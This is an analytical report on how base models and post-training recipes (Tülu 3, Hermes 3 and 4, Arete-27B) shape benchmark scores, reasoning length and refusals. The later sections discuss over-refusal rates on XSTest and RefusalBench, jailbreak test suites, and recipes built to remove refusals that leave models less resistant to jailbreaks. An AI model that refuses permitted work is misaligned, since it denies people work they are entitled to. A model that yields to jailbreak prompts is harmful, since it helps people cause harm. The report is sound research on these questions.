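Qwen3 also has its own tokenizer, which splits the same text into a different number of tokens than Llama's does, so 56 billion tokens is not exactly the same amount of text for both. The versions also differ in prompt format, the markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The 14B model uses ChatML, and the larger ones use Llama 3's format. A different base model does not require a different format, since Nous Research later used the Llama format on a ByteDance model.

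### The length-control stage for Qwen3

The training samples contain at most about 16,000 tokens of reasoning, but the Qwen version often reasoned for much longer. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it reached its limit of 40,960 tokens in 60% of attempts before it finished reasoning and gave an answer. Nous Research added a second SFT stage to teach it to end its reasoning, but judged this stage unnecessary for the two Llama versions.

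Teknium and colleagues gathered about 300,000 prompts, mostly in science, mathematics and programming, and ran the 14B model on them. If it was still reasoning at 30,000 tokens, they inserted the end-of-reasoning marker and let it write its answer. They then trained on these samples, mixed with some of the original SFT data. In the cut-off samples, only the end-of-reasoning marker and the marker that ends the whole reply counted towards the training objective, so the model could learn when to stop without learning to imitate its own overlong reasoning.

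Earlier experiments with a limit of 20,000 tokens had shown why this mattered. When the team trained on the reasoning as well, the model overran more often on three of four tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the rate rose from 18.2% to 49.6%. Teknium and colleagues suspect that long reasoning contains phrases, such as a repeated "Alternatively", that lead to still more reasoning. Training on the markers alone cut the rates on all four tests to 0.6% or less, but the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 55.0 to 35.4. The team therefore raised the limit to 30,000, with these results:

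| Test | Score before | Score after | Overlong before | Overlong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 28.2% | 0.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 48.7 | 46.8 | 25.9% | 0.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 57.4 | 60.2 | 18.2% | 0.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.6 | 42.5 | 60.0% | 0.1% |

The gain of almost 14 points on LiveCodeBench may not be a direct result of the model finishing more answers. As a control in the 20,000-token experiments, the team replaced all 10,709 cut-off samples with ordinary ones from the SFT data. The score rose to 46.0, higher than with length control, although the model still overran on 24.2% of attempts. The team retested the first-stage model twice and got the same low score. They suspect a bug in the first-stage training software that the second stage, which used different software, happened to fix. The second stage also included some reasoning longer than 16,000 tokens.

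Length control clearly stopped the overruns, but much of the improvement in programming may have another cause. If there was a bug, it may also have affected the 70B and 405B models, which had no second stage to correct it. A difference in programming between the Qwen and Llama versions could therefore come from the software as well as the base model.

### Which Qwen3 checkpoint did Hermes 4 start from?

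Alibaba publishes both a base model of this size, Qwen3-14B-Base, and a version it has already post-trained, Qwen3-14B. In the Hermes 4 report, Teknium and colleagues call their starting point "Qwen3 14B" in one place and "Qwen3 14B-base" in another. Nous Research also uses the shorter name in the model card's description, but lists Qwen3-14B-Base in the card's base model field.

Hermes 4 14B more likely started from the base model. A writer might shorten either model's name to "Qwen3 14B" but is unlikely to add "Base" by mistake, and the word appears in two separate documents. The field on the card is still only the developer's statement. Comparing the weights of Hermes 4 14B with those of both candidates would be a stronger test, since finetuning usually leaves a model closer to the one it started from.

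Whether Hermes 4 14B started from Qwen's base model or its finished assistant affects what a comparison between the Qwen and Llama versions can show. If it started from the finished assistant, some of its refusals, its tone and its tendency to reason at length could be left over from Alibaba's post-training. The difference between the two versions would then not strictly be an effect of the base models.

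### Hermes 4.3 on Seed-OSS

For Hermes 4.3, Nous Research switched to a 36B base model from ByteDance, which the model card, *Hermes 4.3*, consistently lists as Seed-OSS-36B-Base. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* gives these reasons for the choice: the model is small enough to run locally, can handle up to 512,000 tokens of context, and is better than the Llama models at reasoning and using tools even before post-training. A base model that can already use tools has probably seen examples of tool use in pretraining, so some Hermes 4.3 behavior that looks like a result of post-training may come from the base model.

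It is less clear how the training data changed. The card repeats the description of the Hermes 4 dataset, including its 5 million samples, but Nous Research's announcement mentions a larger training set and longer context without specifying what the company added. Hermes 4.3 therefore differs from Hermes 4 70B in its base, size, data and context length.

Nous Research trained Hermes 4.3 twice, once in the usual way and once on Psyche, its network for training across data centres over the internet. The two runs used the same base and recipe but different optimizers, the algorithms that update the parameters. The Psyche version scored higher on all 12 tests on the model card, by 2.2 points on average. The largest gap was 5.0 points, on MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning. That consistency suggests the optimizer may have had a real effect, but with only one run of each, the gaps could also be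 luck. Either way, two models with the same base and nearly the same recipe can differ by several points on a single test.

### Releases after Hermes 4.3

Nous Research lists no Hermes language model newer than 4.3 on its release page, where the most recent date is 25 February 2026. It also lists a competitive-programming model that it post-trained from Qwen3 14B, and a 30B mathematics model. In November 2026 it released Arete-27B, which is not a Hermes model but is relevant to how easily post-training can change a model's habits.

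Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes how the company further trained Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B to change its answers to politically sensitive questions about China. The company tested it on 803 prompts and had another model, Grok 4.7, judge whether each answer adopted the Chinese state's account as its own. With reasoning turned off, the share of such answers fell from 22% to 0.9%. Training used about 52.8 million tokens, according to Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors*. That is roughly a thousandth of the Hermes 4 total.

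Nous Research concludes that developers add this kind of bias late in training and only superficially. The experiment shows that a small amount of training can change the behaviour on prompts of this kind. It does not show whether the behaviour came from pretraining or from Alibaba's post-training, because the original Qwen model is evidently Alibaba's finished assistant. The results table labels that model "base", but it answers questions and has a reasoning mode that users can turn off.

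### What Nous Research has made public

Unlike the Hermes 3 dataset, the Hermes 4 dataset does not seem to be public. Nous Research's release list includes only the Hermes 3 data, and the Hugging Face page for the report by Teknium and colleagues links to 38 models but no datasets. The missing link is weak evidence, since the dataset could be online without one.

More of the code is available. The Hermes 4 report links to the Atropos tasks, their checking programs, and modified versions of the training and testing software, but not to DataForge's code. Nous Research's *Hermes 4 Collection* also doesn't include the weights of the 14B model from before length control, whereas Ai2 published the Tülu 3 checkpoints from after each stage.

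Nous Research is unusually open about its evaluations. For Hermes 4, it released the full text of the answers behind its test results, including those from other companies' models, according to its launch announcement. For Hermes 4.3, it released the answers and scores along with the second, conventionally trained model. Researchers can use the answers to recheck the scoring or study how the models write without running them.

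Researchers can repeat Hermes 3's SFT stage on a new base such as OLMo 2, because the data and main settings are public. Doing the same with Hermes 4 would mean recreating most of its 19 billion training tokens.

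## How do benchmark scores change with the base model?

Changing the base model while keeping the post-training recipe fixed can move a benchmark score by almost 20 points or by almost nothing, depending on the skill tested. The scores here are useful for comparing base models, but today's best models score far higher on most of these tests.

### One SFT mix on four base models

In the cleanest comparison, Lambert and colleagues trained four base models on the full Tülu 3 SFT mix and tested them on school arithmetic (GSM8K) and competition math problems (MATH).

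| Base model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 76.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.4 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 | 91.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 56.4 | 86.3 |

Replacing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen 2.5 7B raises the MATH score by 17.9 points but GSM8K by only 3.0. Qwen 2.5 Math, whose pretraining included extra mathematical text, scores about 7 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B on each test. It beats Llama 3.1 70B on MATH with a tenth of the parameters. Each score comes from a single run, but a 17.9-point gap is far too large to be luck. Ai2 developed the training mix on Llama, so any bias in the recipe probably favors Llama.

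Lambert and colleagues also retrained Llama 3.1 8B without any of the mathematics data in the mix. Its score fell by 12.1 points on GSM8K, which tests school arithmetic, and by 8.0 points on MATH, which uses competition problems. Removing the data changed the GSM8K score about four times as much as switching from Llama to Qwen did, but changed the MATH score less than half as much.

The base models differ much more on GSM8K than the fine-tuned models do. Walsh and colleagues tested both before any post-training and found 56.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and 81.5 for Qwen 2.5 7B. After SFT, Llama's score was about 20 points higher and Qwen's slightly lower, which reduced the gap from 25.0 points to 3.0. The tests before and after SFT differ somewhat in format, so Qwen's small drop means little, but Qwen clearly had most of this skill already.

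The Tülu 3 mix also left some of Qwen's ability unused. Alibaba's assistant built on Qwen 2.5 7B scores 69.9 on MATH, about 20 points more than the Tülu 3 SFT version, though Alibaba trained its assistant further after SFT.

### Tülu 3 on Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2

The finished Tülu 3 models cover more skills, but their recipes differ in the ways already described. The table compares the two base models and the assistants Ai2 made from them. A positive gap means Llama is ahead. Walsh and colleagues reported only some of the tests for the base models.

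| Test | Llama 3.1 8B base | OLMo 2 7B base | Gap | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B Instruct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 66.9 | 63.7 | +3.2 | 68.2 | 61.3 | +6.9 |
| PopQA (facts about people, places and works) | – | – | – | 29.1 | 23.2 | +5.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | – | – | – | 55.0 | 56.5 | −1.5 |
| BigBenchHard (hard reasoning tasks) | – | – | – | 69.0 | 51.4 | +17.6 |
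| DROP (reading, with counting and arithmetic) | 56.4 | 60.9 | −4.5 | 62.6 | 60.5 | +2.1 |
| GSM8K | 56.5 | 67.5 | −11.0 | 87.6 | 85.1 | +2.5 |
| MATH | – | – | – | 43.7 | 32.5 | +11.2 |

Before post-training, OLMo 2 7B averaged 62.9 on Ai2's ten tests, slightly ahead of Llama 3.1 8B at 61.8. After post-training, the Llama version led on six of the seven tests above. The gap widened on MMLU and reversed on DROP and GSM8K.

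OLMo 2's mid-training data contained a lot of school arithmetic, so its base model started with a higher GSM8K score and had less to gain. Post-training brought both models to about the same score.

The change on MMLU may be partly due to how the test is run, since the assistants reason in writing before they answer. This explains the DROP results less well, because the assistants answer that test directly and without the chat format. The Llama version gained 6.2 points on DROP, while the OLMo version lost 0.4. Perhaps the mix suits Llama better because Ai2 built it around Llama's weaknesses. Or perhaps Llama's base model had abilities that the earlier tests didn't detect, since Ai2 estimates that Meta used four times as much computation to pretrain it as Ai2 used for OLMo. The published scores are consistent with both explanations.

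The largest gap, on BigBenchHard, was already 20.1 points after SFT, so DPO and RLVR did not cause it. It is unknown whether the gap existed before SFT. The OLMo 2 13B assistant scores 63.0 on this test and the 32B assistant scores 70.6, so OLMo 2 needs about four times as many parameters to match Tülu 3 8B. It needs far fewer on other tests, so no single number describes the base effect for this pair. The 13B assistant already equals Tülu 3 8B on MMLU and beats it by 8.9 points on DROP.

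The averages that Ai2 publishes can mislead because they cover different sets of tests. Lambert and colleagues average 12 tests and give Tülu 3 8B a score of 65.1. Walsh and colleagues give the same model 60.7 on 10 tests, leaving out two coding tests on which it does well. They also list a safety score for it that is about 10 points lower, which reduces the average by about a point. OLMo 2 7B Instruct averages 56.5 on the same 10 tests. Comparing that with 65.1 gives a gap of 8.6 points, about twice the 4.2-point gap on matching tests. The average for Tülu 3 405B covers another set, without TruthfulQA or DROP.

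### What DPO and RLVR add on each base

Ai2 tested its models after each post-training stage, so its results show whether the later stages help one base model more than another. The table gives the change in score from the SFT version to the finished assistant.

| Model | MMLU | BigBenchHard | DROP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (Llama) | +2.3 | −0.7 | +1.3 | +11.4 | +12.2 |
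| Tülu 3 70B (Llama) | +4.2 | +2.4 | −2.9 | +2.4 | +9.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B (Llama) | +2.6 | +0.6 | – | +1.9 | +3.9 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +3.6 | +2.2 | +0.8 | +16.2 | +7.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.2 | +1.8 | +0.9 | +10.5 | +7.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | +0.5 | +3.1 | +0.2 | +11.1 | +9.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | +1.2 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +9.2 | +13.8 |

The stages after SFT change scores in much the same way on both bases. Mathematics scores improve a great deal, except on GSM8K for the two largest Llama models, which were already above 90. Knowledge, reasoning and reading scores change by a few points at most, so the differences between models after SFT largely remain. Mathematics is the exception, with the gap on MATH between Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B growing from 6.2 points after SFT to 11.2.

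DPO produces most of the improvement on MATH for most base models, even though RLVR is the stage that rewards correct answers in mathematics. DPO accounts for 10.5 of the 12.2 points that Tülu 3 8B gains, and for 5.0 of OLMo 2 7B's 7.2. RLVR adds more than DPO on the smallest and largest models. For OLMo 2 1B, DPO adds 0.9 points and RLVR adds 6.6. For Tülu 3 405B, DPO lowers the score by 3.5 points and RLVR raises it by 7.4.

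The stages after SFT do not consistently improve coding scores. Tülu 3 8B fell from 86.2 to 83.9 on HumanEval between SFT and the final model, and the 70B and 405B versions changed by half a point or less. Ai2 did not test OLMo 2 on code because coding was not a target skill, but *LUMOS* (2026) gives results for the 7B, 13B and 32B models on two coding benchmarks. It compares the SFT and RLVR versions by whether at least one of two, or one of four, attempts succeeds. The RLVR version is ahead in 4 of the 12 comparisons and behind in 8, by 3.2 points at most. *LUMOS* attributes this to RLVR, but the finished OLMo 2 models also went through DPO, so both stages could have contributed. Scores differ more by model size. With two attempts on one of the benchmarks, the SFT models score 45.3 at 7B, 50.0 at 13B and 58.1 at 32B.

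### Hermes 3 and Tülu 3 on the same Llama models

Some of these skills depend more on the recipe than others. Because Nous Research and Ai2 both started from Llama 3.1, and Lambert and colleagues tested both sets of models, the recipe effect is easy to calculate. On MATH, Tülu 3 leads Hermes 3 by 21.1 points at 70B and by 8.9 at 405B. On MMLU, PopQA, BigBenchHard, GSM8K and HumanEval, no gap at either size exceeds 3.6 points. (On a stricter version of HumanEval, Tülu 3 405B leads by 6.0.)

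This fits the much smaller share of mathematics in the Hermes 3 data. The narrower gap at 405B also suggests that the recipe matters less for mathematics when the base is larger, although both developers changed their settings between sizes. Factual recall hardly depends on the recipe. At 70B, PopQA scores are 48.1 for Hermes 3, 46.5 for Tülu 3 and 46.4 for Meta's own assistant.

### Hermes 4 on Qwen3 and Llama 3.1

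For Hermes 4, the base model and the size change together. Teknium and colleagues tested each model, along with Alibaba's own Qwen3 14B assistant, with reasoning on and off. Each cell gives the score with reasoning on, then off. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and SimpleQA asks short factual questions.

| Test | Hermes 4 14B (Qwen3) | Hermes 4 70B (Llama) | Hermes 4 405B (Llama) | Alibaba's Qwen3 14B |
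|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 91.1 / 76.3 | 95.5 / 71.0 | 96.2 / 73.8 | 97.2 / 88.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 55.4 / 11.0 | 73.5 / 9.5 | 81.9 / 11.4 | 77.5 / 28.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 60.2 / 39.0 | 66.1 / 33.3 | 70.6 / 39.4 | 62.0 / 53.5 |
| BigBenchHard | 84.4 / 74.0 | 87.8 / 80.5 | 86.3 / 68.7 | 86.6 / 82.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 42.5 / 35.0 | 50.5 / 25.5 | 61.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 29.2 |
| MMLU | 84.1 / 79.2 | 88.4 / 76.7 | 87.2 / 73.6 | 84.7 / 81.5 |
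| MMLU-Pro | 74.3 / 61.9 | 80.7 / 54.9 | 80.6 / 58.3 | 77.5 / 70.1 |
| SimpleQA | 5.5 / 4.3 | 17.9 / 13.3 | 25.8 / 22.1 | 5.6 / 4.7 |
| DROP | 84.5 / 73.9 | 85.0 / 78.4 | 83.5 / 77.6 | 89.4 / 75.0 |

The 70B model scores higher than the 14B model on all nine tests with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the 14B model scores higher on six of the nine, including coding and competition mathematics.

Walsh and colleagues tested Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 70B as base models on three of the same benchmarks. The next table shows Qwen's lead over Llama at each point.

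| Test | Base models | Hermes 4, reasoning off | Hermes 4, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +1.5 | +2.5 | −4.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | +8.6 | +7.0 | −6.4 |
| DROP | −3.9 | −4.5 | −0.5 |

With reasoning off, Hermes 4 preserved the gaps between the base models almost exactly, even though the two groups of researchers used different test software. With reasoning on, the Llama version moved ahead on both versions of MMLU and lost most of its lead on DROP. Which base appears better can therefore depend on whether reasoning is on. Three tests are too few to establish a rule, and the 14B model's extra length-control training could also have affected its reasoning.

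Scores with reasoning off also reflect more than the base model. In this mode, the 405B model scores 73.6 on MMLU, below the 70B model's 76.7, but it reaches 87.2 when it reasons first. It evidently has the knowledge but does not always produce the right answer without reasoning.

Alibaba's assistant beats Hermes 4 14B on all nine tests with reasoning on, and on all but LiveCodeBench with reasoning off. If both models started from the same base, these gaps come from their post-training recipes. On AIME 2024 with reasoning on, Alibaba's assistant scores 22.1 points higher, which is more than the 18.1 points Hermes 4 gains when its base changes from Qwen3 14B to Llama 3.1 70B. On SimpleQA, the two assistants differ by only 0.1 points. As with PopQA, post-training hardly changes how many facts a model can recall.

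### The same reinforcement learning on ten models

Ai2's stage-by-stage scores do not show whether RLVR teaches a skill or brings out one that the base model already has. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by running the same RLVR procedure on ten models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 families. They kept the prompts and settings constant and replaced the reward for correct answers with less and less informative ones. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4 on MATH-500, the gains were:

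| What earns the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance: each answer has a 50% probability of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer placed in the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, yet they produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. On OLMo 2 7B and its SFT version, only rewarding correct answers brought a significant gain. The uninformative rewards also failed on the Llama models in nearly every case. The exact gains are less certain than this pattern, since Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a post by one of the paper's authors, gives 15.8 points for random rewards.

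Shao and colleagues attribute much of the difference to what they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes Python in 65% of its answers, although it cannot run the code and has to predict the output. It gets 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more, and accuracy rose with it.

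One experiment tested whether writing code affected the scores by making each model begin its answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4 to 64.4, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's fell from 36.8 to 15.2.

Post-training can also create the habit of writing code in answers. OLMo 2's base model never did this, but the SFT version did it 98% of the time. The SFT version got 21.0% of its answers with code right, compared with 40.0% of those without. A likely source of the habit is NuminaMath-TIR, a part of the Tülu 3 mix whose solutions use Python. When Shao and colleagues rewarded the box format only in answers without Python, the SFT version gained 8.9 points, whereas rewarding the format alone had made it worse.

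Random rewards can push a model in a particular direction because GRPO stops counting changes in a token's probability beyond a set limit. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. A token with a probability of 0.9 could rise to 1.08, which is above the maximum of 1, so the limit never blocks its rise. Random pushes up and down would otherwise cancel out, but the limit leaves a small net push towards whatever the model already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math is code.

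When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though results varied widely between runs. They left the exact mechanism open in the first version of the paper, but made this bias their main explanation in the February 2026 revision.

### Replies to the random-reward result

Several replies question what the gains on Qwen represent. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that the paper, like several others, understates the starting scores. They think better prompts, answer extraction and sampling settings could produce much of the improvement without training.

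Other results support them. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that a single worked example in the prompt lifts Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0 to 75.4 on the same test, higher than the 70.8 it reached after training on random rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the original team, reports that even an irrelevant prompt can add 19.4 points. But format doesn't explain all of the improvement, since training on the single worked example with RLVR still beat putting it in the prompt.

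Another possibility is that Qwen saw the test questions during pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the results to such contamination. The original paper's results on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, also hint at this. Every reward except the correct one changed the score there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches for layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling answers. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model gets it right only after training, which assumes part of what the paper sets out to explain.

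*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) uses training data not listed among Qwen2.5-Math's sources and concludes that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are. The model could still have seen the test questions elsewhere, so it remains unclear whether it memorized them.

Uninformative rewards can also help models outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that they helped a Llama model on two kinds of task, Operation and Counterfactual, where it almost never wrote code. Such training can therefore strengthen habits other than code reasoning, and a model's family does not determine whether it will benefit.

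The evidence from Llama and OLMo 2 makes it more likely that Tülu 3's gains in mathematics from RLVR depend on correct rewards. However, Ai2 applied RLVR after DPO, and Shao and colleagues ran most of their tests on models without DPO. Repeating the Tülu 3 RLVR stage with random rewards on both base models would test this directly.

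## Do refusals follow the recipe or the base model?

Under Tülu 3, refusals mostly follow the recipe. After SFT, six of Ai2's seven models have safety scores within 1.5 points of each other, although their base models come from two developers and range from 1B to 70B parameters. The base model may matter more for Hermes, whose Qwen and Llama versions score about the same when they answer directly but far apart when they reason first. Ai2 and Nous Research measure refusals in nearly opposite ways, so their scores can't be compared directly.

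### What the two measures reward

The Tülu 3 safety average is the mean of six tests. Several of them use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

| Test | Prompts |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 321 harmful requests, some of them for copyrighted text |
| WildGuardTest | 1,725 items, 55% plain and 45% adversarial |
| Do-Anything-Now | 300 harmful requests inside well-known jailbreak templates |
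| JailbreakTrigger | 400 prompts that use 13 methods of attack |
| WildJailbreakTest | 2,000 disguised harmful requests and 210 harmless ones that look similar |
| XSTest | 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones with similar wording |

The WildGuard classifier labels each answer as a refusal or not. In four of the tests, a model earns credit only for refusing. In XSTest and WildJailbreakTest, it also earns credit for helping with harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

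A model that refused everything would score 100 on the first four tests and 44 on XSTest. It would score 50 on WildJailbreakTest if the two parts have equal weight, as they do in the version Ettinger and colleagues describe for Olmo 3. Its average would then be about 82, and a model that never refused would average about 18. An average in the 80s therefore doesn't show that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. XSTest is a better guide because a model that refuses everything scores below 50 on it.

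For RefusalBench, Teknium and colleagues listed 32 categories of request that leading models usually refuse, and wrote 166 prompts to cover them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judges whether each answer is a refusal. In 29 categories, the model earns credit for answering. In the other three, it earns credit for refusing: specific harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm. The score is therefore not a refusal rate, or even the share of questions answered. With w for the share of prompts in the three reversed categories, it is

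score = (1 − w)(1 − r) + w · q

where r is the refusal rate in the 29 ordinary categories and q is the refusal rate in the reversed ones. If the prompts are spread evenly, w is 3/32, so a model that always refused would score about 9 and one that never refused about 91. Hermes 4 405B scores 43.2 without reasoning. Depending on q, it refuses between 52% and 63% of the ordinary prompts, which is a lot for a model that Nous Research calls neutrally aligned.

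A model that refused everything would score 9 if the prompts were spread evenly across categories, which is only an assumption. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores lower than that, at 4.8. Perhaps the reversed categories have fewer prompts than average, or perhaps the judge doesn't count a supportive reply to someone in distress as a refusal.

With only 166 prompts, a score near 50 has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 166), or about 4 points. Nous Research averages five runs, which reduces the error from randomness in a model's answers but not the error from the choice of prompts. The standard error of the difference between two models is at most about 5.5 points, and probably less, since both are tested on the same prompts. The Tülu 3 tests are larger, and a similar calculation for Tülu 3 8B gives a standard error of about 0.7 points.

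Five models from other developers have scores on both measures.

| Model | Tülu 3 safety average | RefusalBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 17.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta's assistant) | 86.8 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.9 | 16.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (Alibaba's assistant) | 75.0 | 36.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.2 | 28.1 |

The three models with the highest safety averages have the lowest RefusalBench scores. The two measures correspond only loosely, partly because Nous Research and Ai2 did not always test the same version of a model. For DeepSeek V3, Nous Research used the March 2025 version and Ai2 used an earlier one. Still, behavior that raises a model's score on one measure generally lowers its score on the other.

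### Tülu 3 on Llama and OLMo 2

The table gives the safety average after each stage of Tülu 3.

| Base model | After SFT | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 93.2 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 94.6 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 94.3 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 93.8 | 91.9 | 85.9 |

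Except for Llama 405B, the SFT models have almost the same safety scores. OLMo 2 1B scores 36 on MMLU and OLMo 2 32B scores 76, yet their safety scores differ by only 0.6 points. Learning to refuse these requests evidently requires little of the extra ability that a larger base model has.

Llama 405B may score lower because of its training settings. Lambert and colleagues trained it with the same learning rate as the 70B model but with twice as many examples in each update, so it had half as many updates on the same data. The base model is a less likely cause, since Meta's and Nous Research's assistants both score higher at 405B than at 70B.

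The models' safety scores diverge after SFT. DPO lowers the score of every model, by 0.9 to 5.9 points. The average drop is larger for the Llama models (4.5 points) than for the OLMo 2 models (2.5), but the two families also use different preference pairs, so the base models may not explain the difference. One reason for the decline could be that GPT-4o doesn't rate responses for harmlessness, so it can rate a response that complies with a disguised harmful request above one that refuses.

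RLVR usually makes little difference. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) likewise finds negligible changes in how harmful models' answers are after RLVR. OLMo 2 32B is an exception, with a drop of 6.0 points. The next largest drop is 2.3 points, for OLMo 2 1B. Ai2 trained only these two models with GRPO instead of PPO, so the algorithm may matter, though the 32B model also had the highest learning rate listed for this stage. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* also finds that SFT makes models substantially more harmful, but Tülu 3's SFT models are its safest, presumably because the SFT mix contains so many safety examples.

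OLMo 2 7B leads Llama 3.1 8B by 1.5 points after SFT and by 7.8 points at the end of training. Ai2's report on OLMo 2 gives Tülu 3 8B a safety score about 10 points lower than the one used here, which would widen the gap. But the finished OLMo 2 models differ from each other by up to 7.4 points, even though they share a maker and most of their pretraining data. The 7.8-point gap is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the Llama and OLMo 2 families.

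### Which refusals change

The component scores show where the later stages reduce refusals. The last two columns give the scores for Meta's assistant and Hermes 3, which were both trained from the same 70B base model.

| Test | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B SFT | Tülu 3 70B | Meta 70B | Hermes 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 98.4 | 94.7 | 98.8 | 97.8 | 80.6 | 54.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 99.2 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 81.3 | 66.6 |
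| Do-Anything-Now | 88.3 | 62.0 | 93.7 | 67.7 | 80.0 | 26.7 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 95.8 | 85.5 | 95.3 | 86.7 | 71.0 | 56.3 |
| WildJailbreakTest | 86.7 | 78.8 | 88.6 | 86.2 | 59.2 | 53.8 |
| XSTest | 90.4 | 93.3 | 91.1 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 89.3 |

The Do-Anything-Now score falls by about 26 points at both sizes, even though the 70B base is nearly nine times as large as the 8B. This drop accounts for more than half of the decline in the 8B model's average and about 70% of the decline in the 70B model's. The finished models still refuse nearly all the requests in HarmBench and WildGuardTest, so they have mainly lost resistance to certain jailbreaks.

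XSTest accuracy moves the other way, rising by 2.9 points at 8B and 1.3 at 70B. Lambert and colleagues report only overall accuracy on this test, not the over-refusal rate, but the accuracy puts an upper limit on that rate. Tülu 3 8B gets 30 of the 450 prompts wrong (6.7%). Even if all 30 were safe requests that it refused, its over-refusal rate would be 12%. For the SFT version, the limit is 17%. The recipe therefore did not achieve its high safety scores by teaching the models to refuse anything that looks dangerous, at least on simple requests like these.

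The 8B model's refusal rate also varies by subject. It refuses every copyright request in HarmBench at every stage, whereas Meta's 8B assistant refuses 75%. It refuses 100% of misinformation requests after SFT and 80% in the finished model, compared with 67% for Meta's assistant. Both models share the same base, so these differences come from the two developers' post-training.

Tülu 3's safety scores warrant some caution because its training data and its tests are closely related. Before cleaning, WildChat overlapped with 54% of the prompts in Do-Anything-Now, and WildGuardMix overlapped with 40% of them and with 19% of those in JailbreakTrigger. Lambert and colleagues removed the matching prompts. But members of the team also helped create two of the six safety tests, the classifier that judges all six, and the WildJailbreak and WildGuard training data. For most other skills, the team held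 back some tests until the end of development, but it held back none for safety.

### Training without the safety data

Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8B SFT model without the safety examples, which make up about an eighth of the recipe's data. Its safety average fell from 93.1 to 74.7. That 18.4-point drop is far larger than the differences between base models in the SFT column.

The score of 74.7 is also well above the 18 points that a model would get for never refusing, so some refusals must come from something other than the safety data. The rest of the mix, including WildChat, is one possible source, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote many of its answers and sometimes decline requests themselves. Removing WildChat while keeping the safety data raised the score to 95.2, so real conversations apparently weakened refusals slightly when the model also had thousands of examples of refusing.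 They might strengthen refusals without those examples, but the team did not report a run that removed both WildChat and the safety data.

The base model is the other possible source of refusals. Web pages collected since the release of ChatGPT include many chatbot refusals, and a base model can learn to imitate them. The ablation can't separate the base model's influence from the effect of the remaining answers. Experiments that add safety text near the end of pretraining test that influence more directly.

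Lambert and colleagues also tested three other 8B SFT models, all built on Llama 3.0 or 3.1. The older Tülu 2 mix gives a safety average of 70.7, compared with 47.8 for the MAmmoTH2 mix and 43.5 for one from the RLHFlow project. With Tülu 3 included, the scores span about 50 points on nearly the same base. If Llama does bring a tendency to refuse, SFT data can evidently strengthen or weaken it a great deal.

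### Three recipes on one base

The table compares the finished assistants that Meta, Ai2 and Nous Research built on the same Llama 3.1 bases.

| Size | Meta | Tülu 3 | Hermes 3 | Tülu 3 minus Hermes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 75.2 | 85.5 | – | – |
| 70B | 76.5 | 88.3 | 57.9 | 30.4 |
| 405B | 86.8 | 86.7 | 65.8 | 20.9 |

At 405B, Meta's recipe and Tülu 3 give almost the same score, and Hermes 3 is 21 points lower. Scores differ by 21 to 30 points between a recipe designed to remove refusals and one designed to teach them, compared with at most 7.8 points between any two finished models trained with the Tülu 3 recipe.

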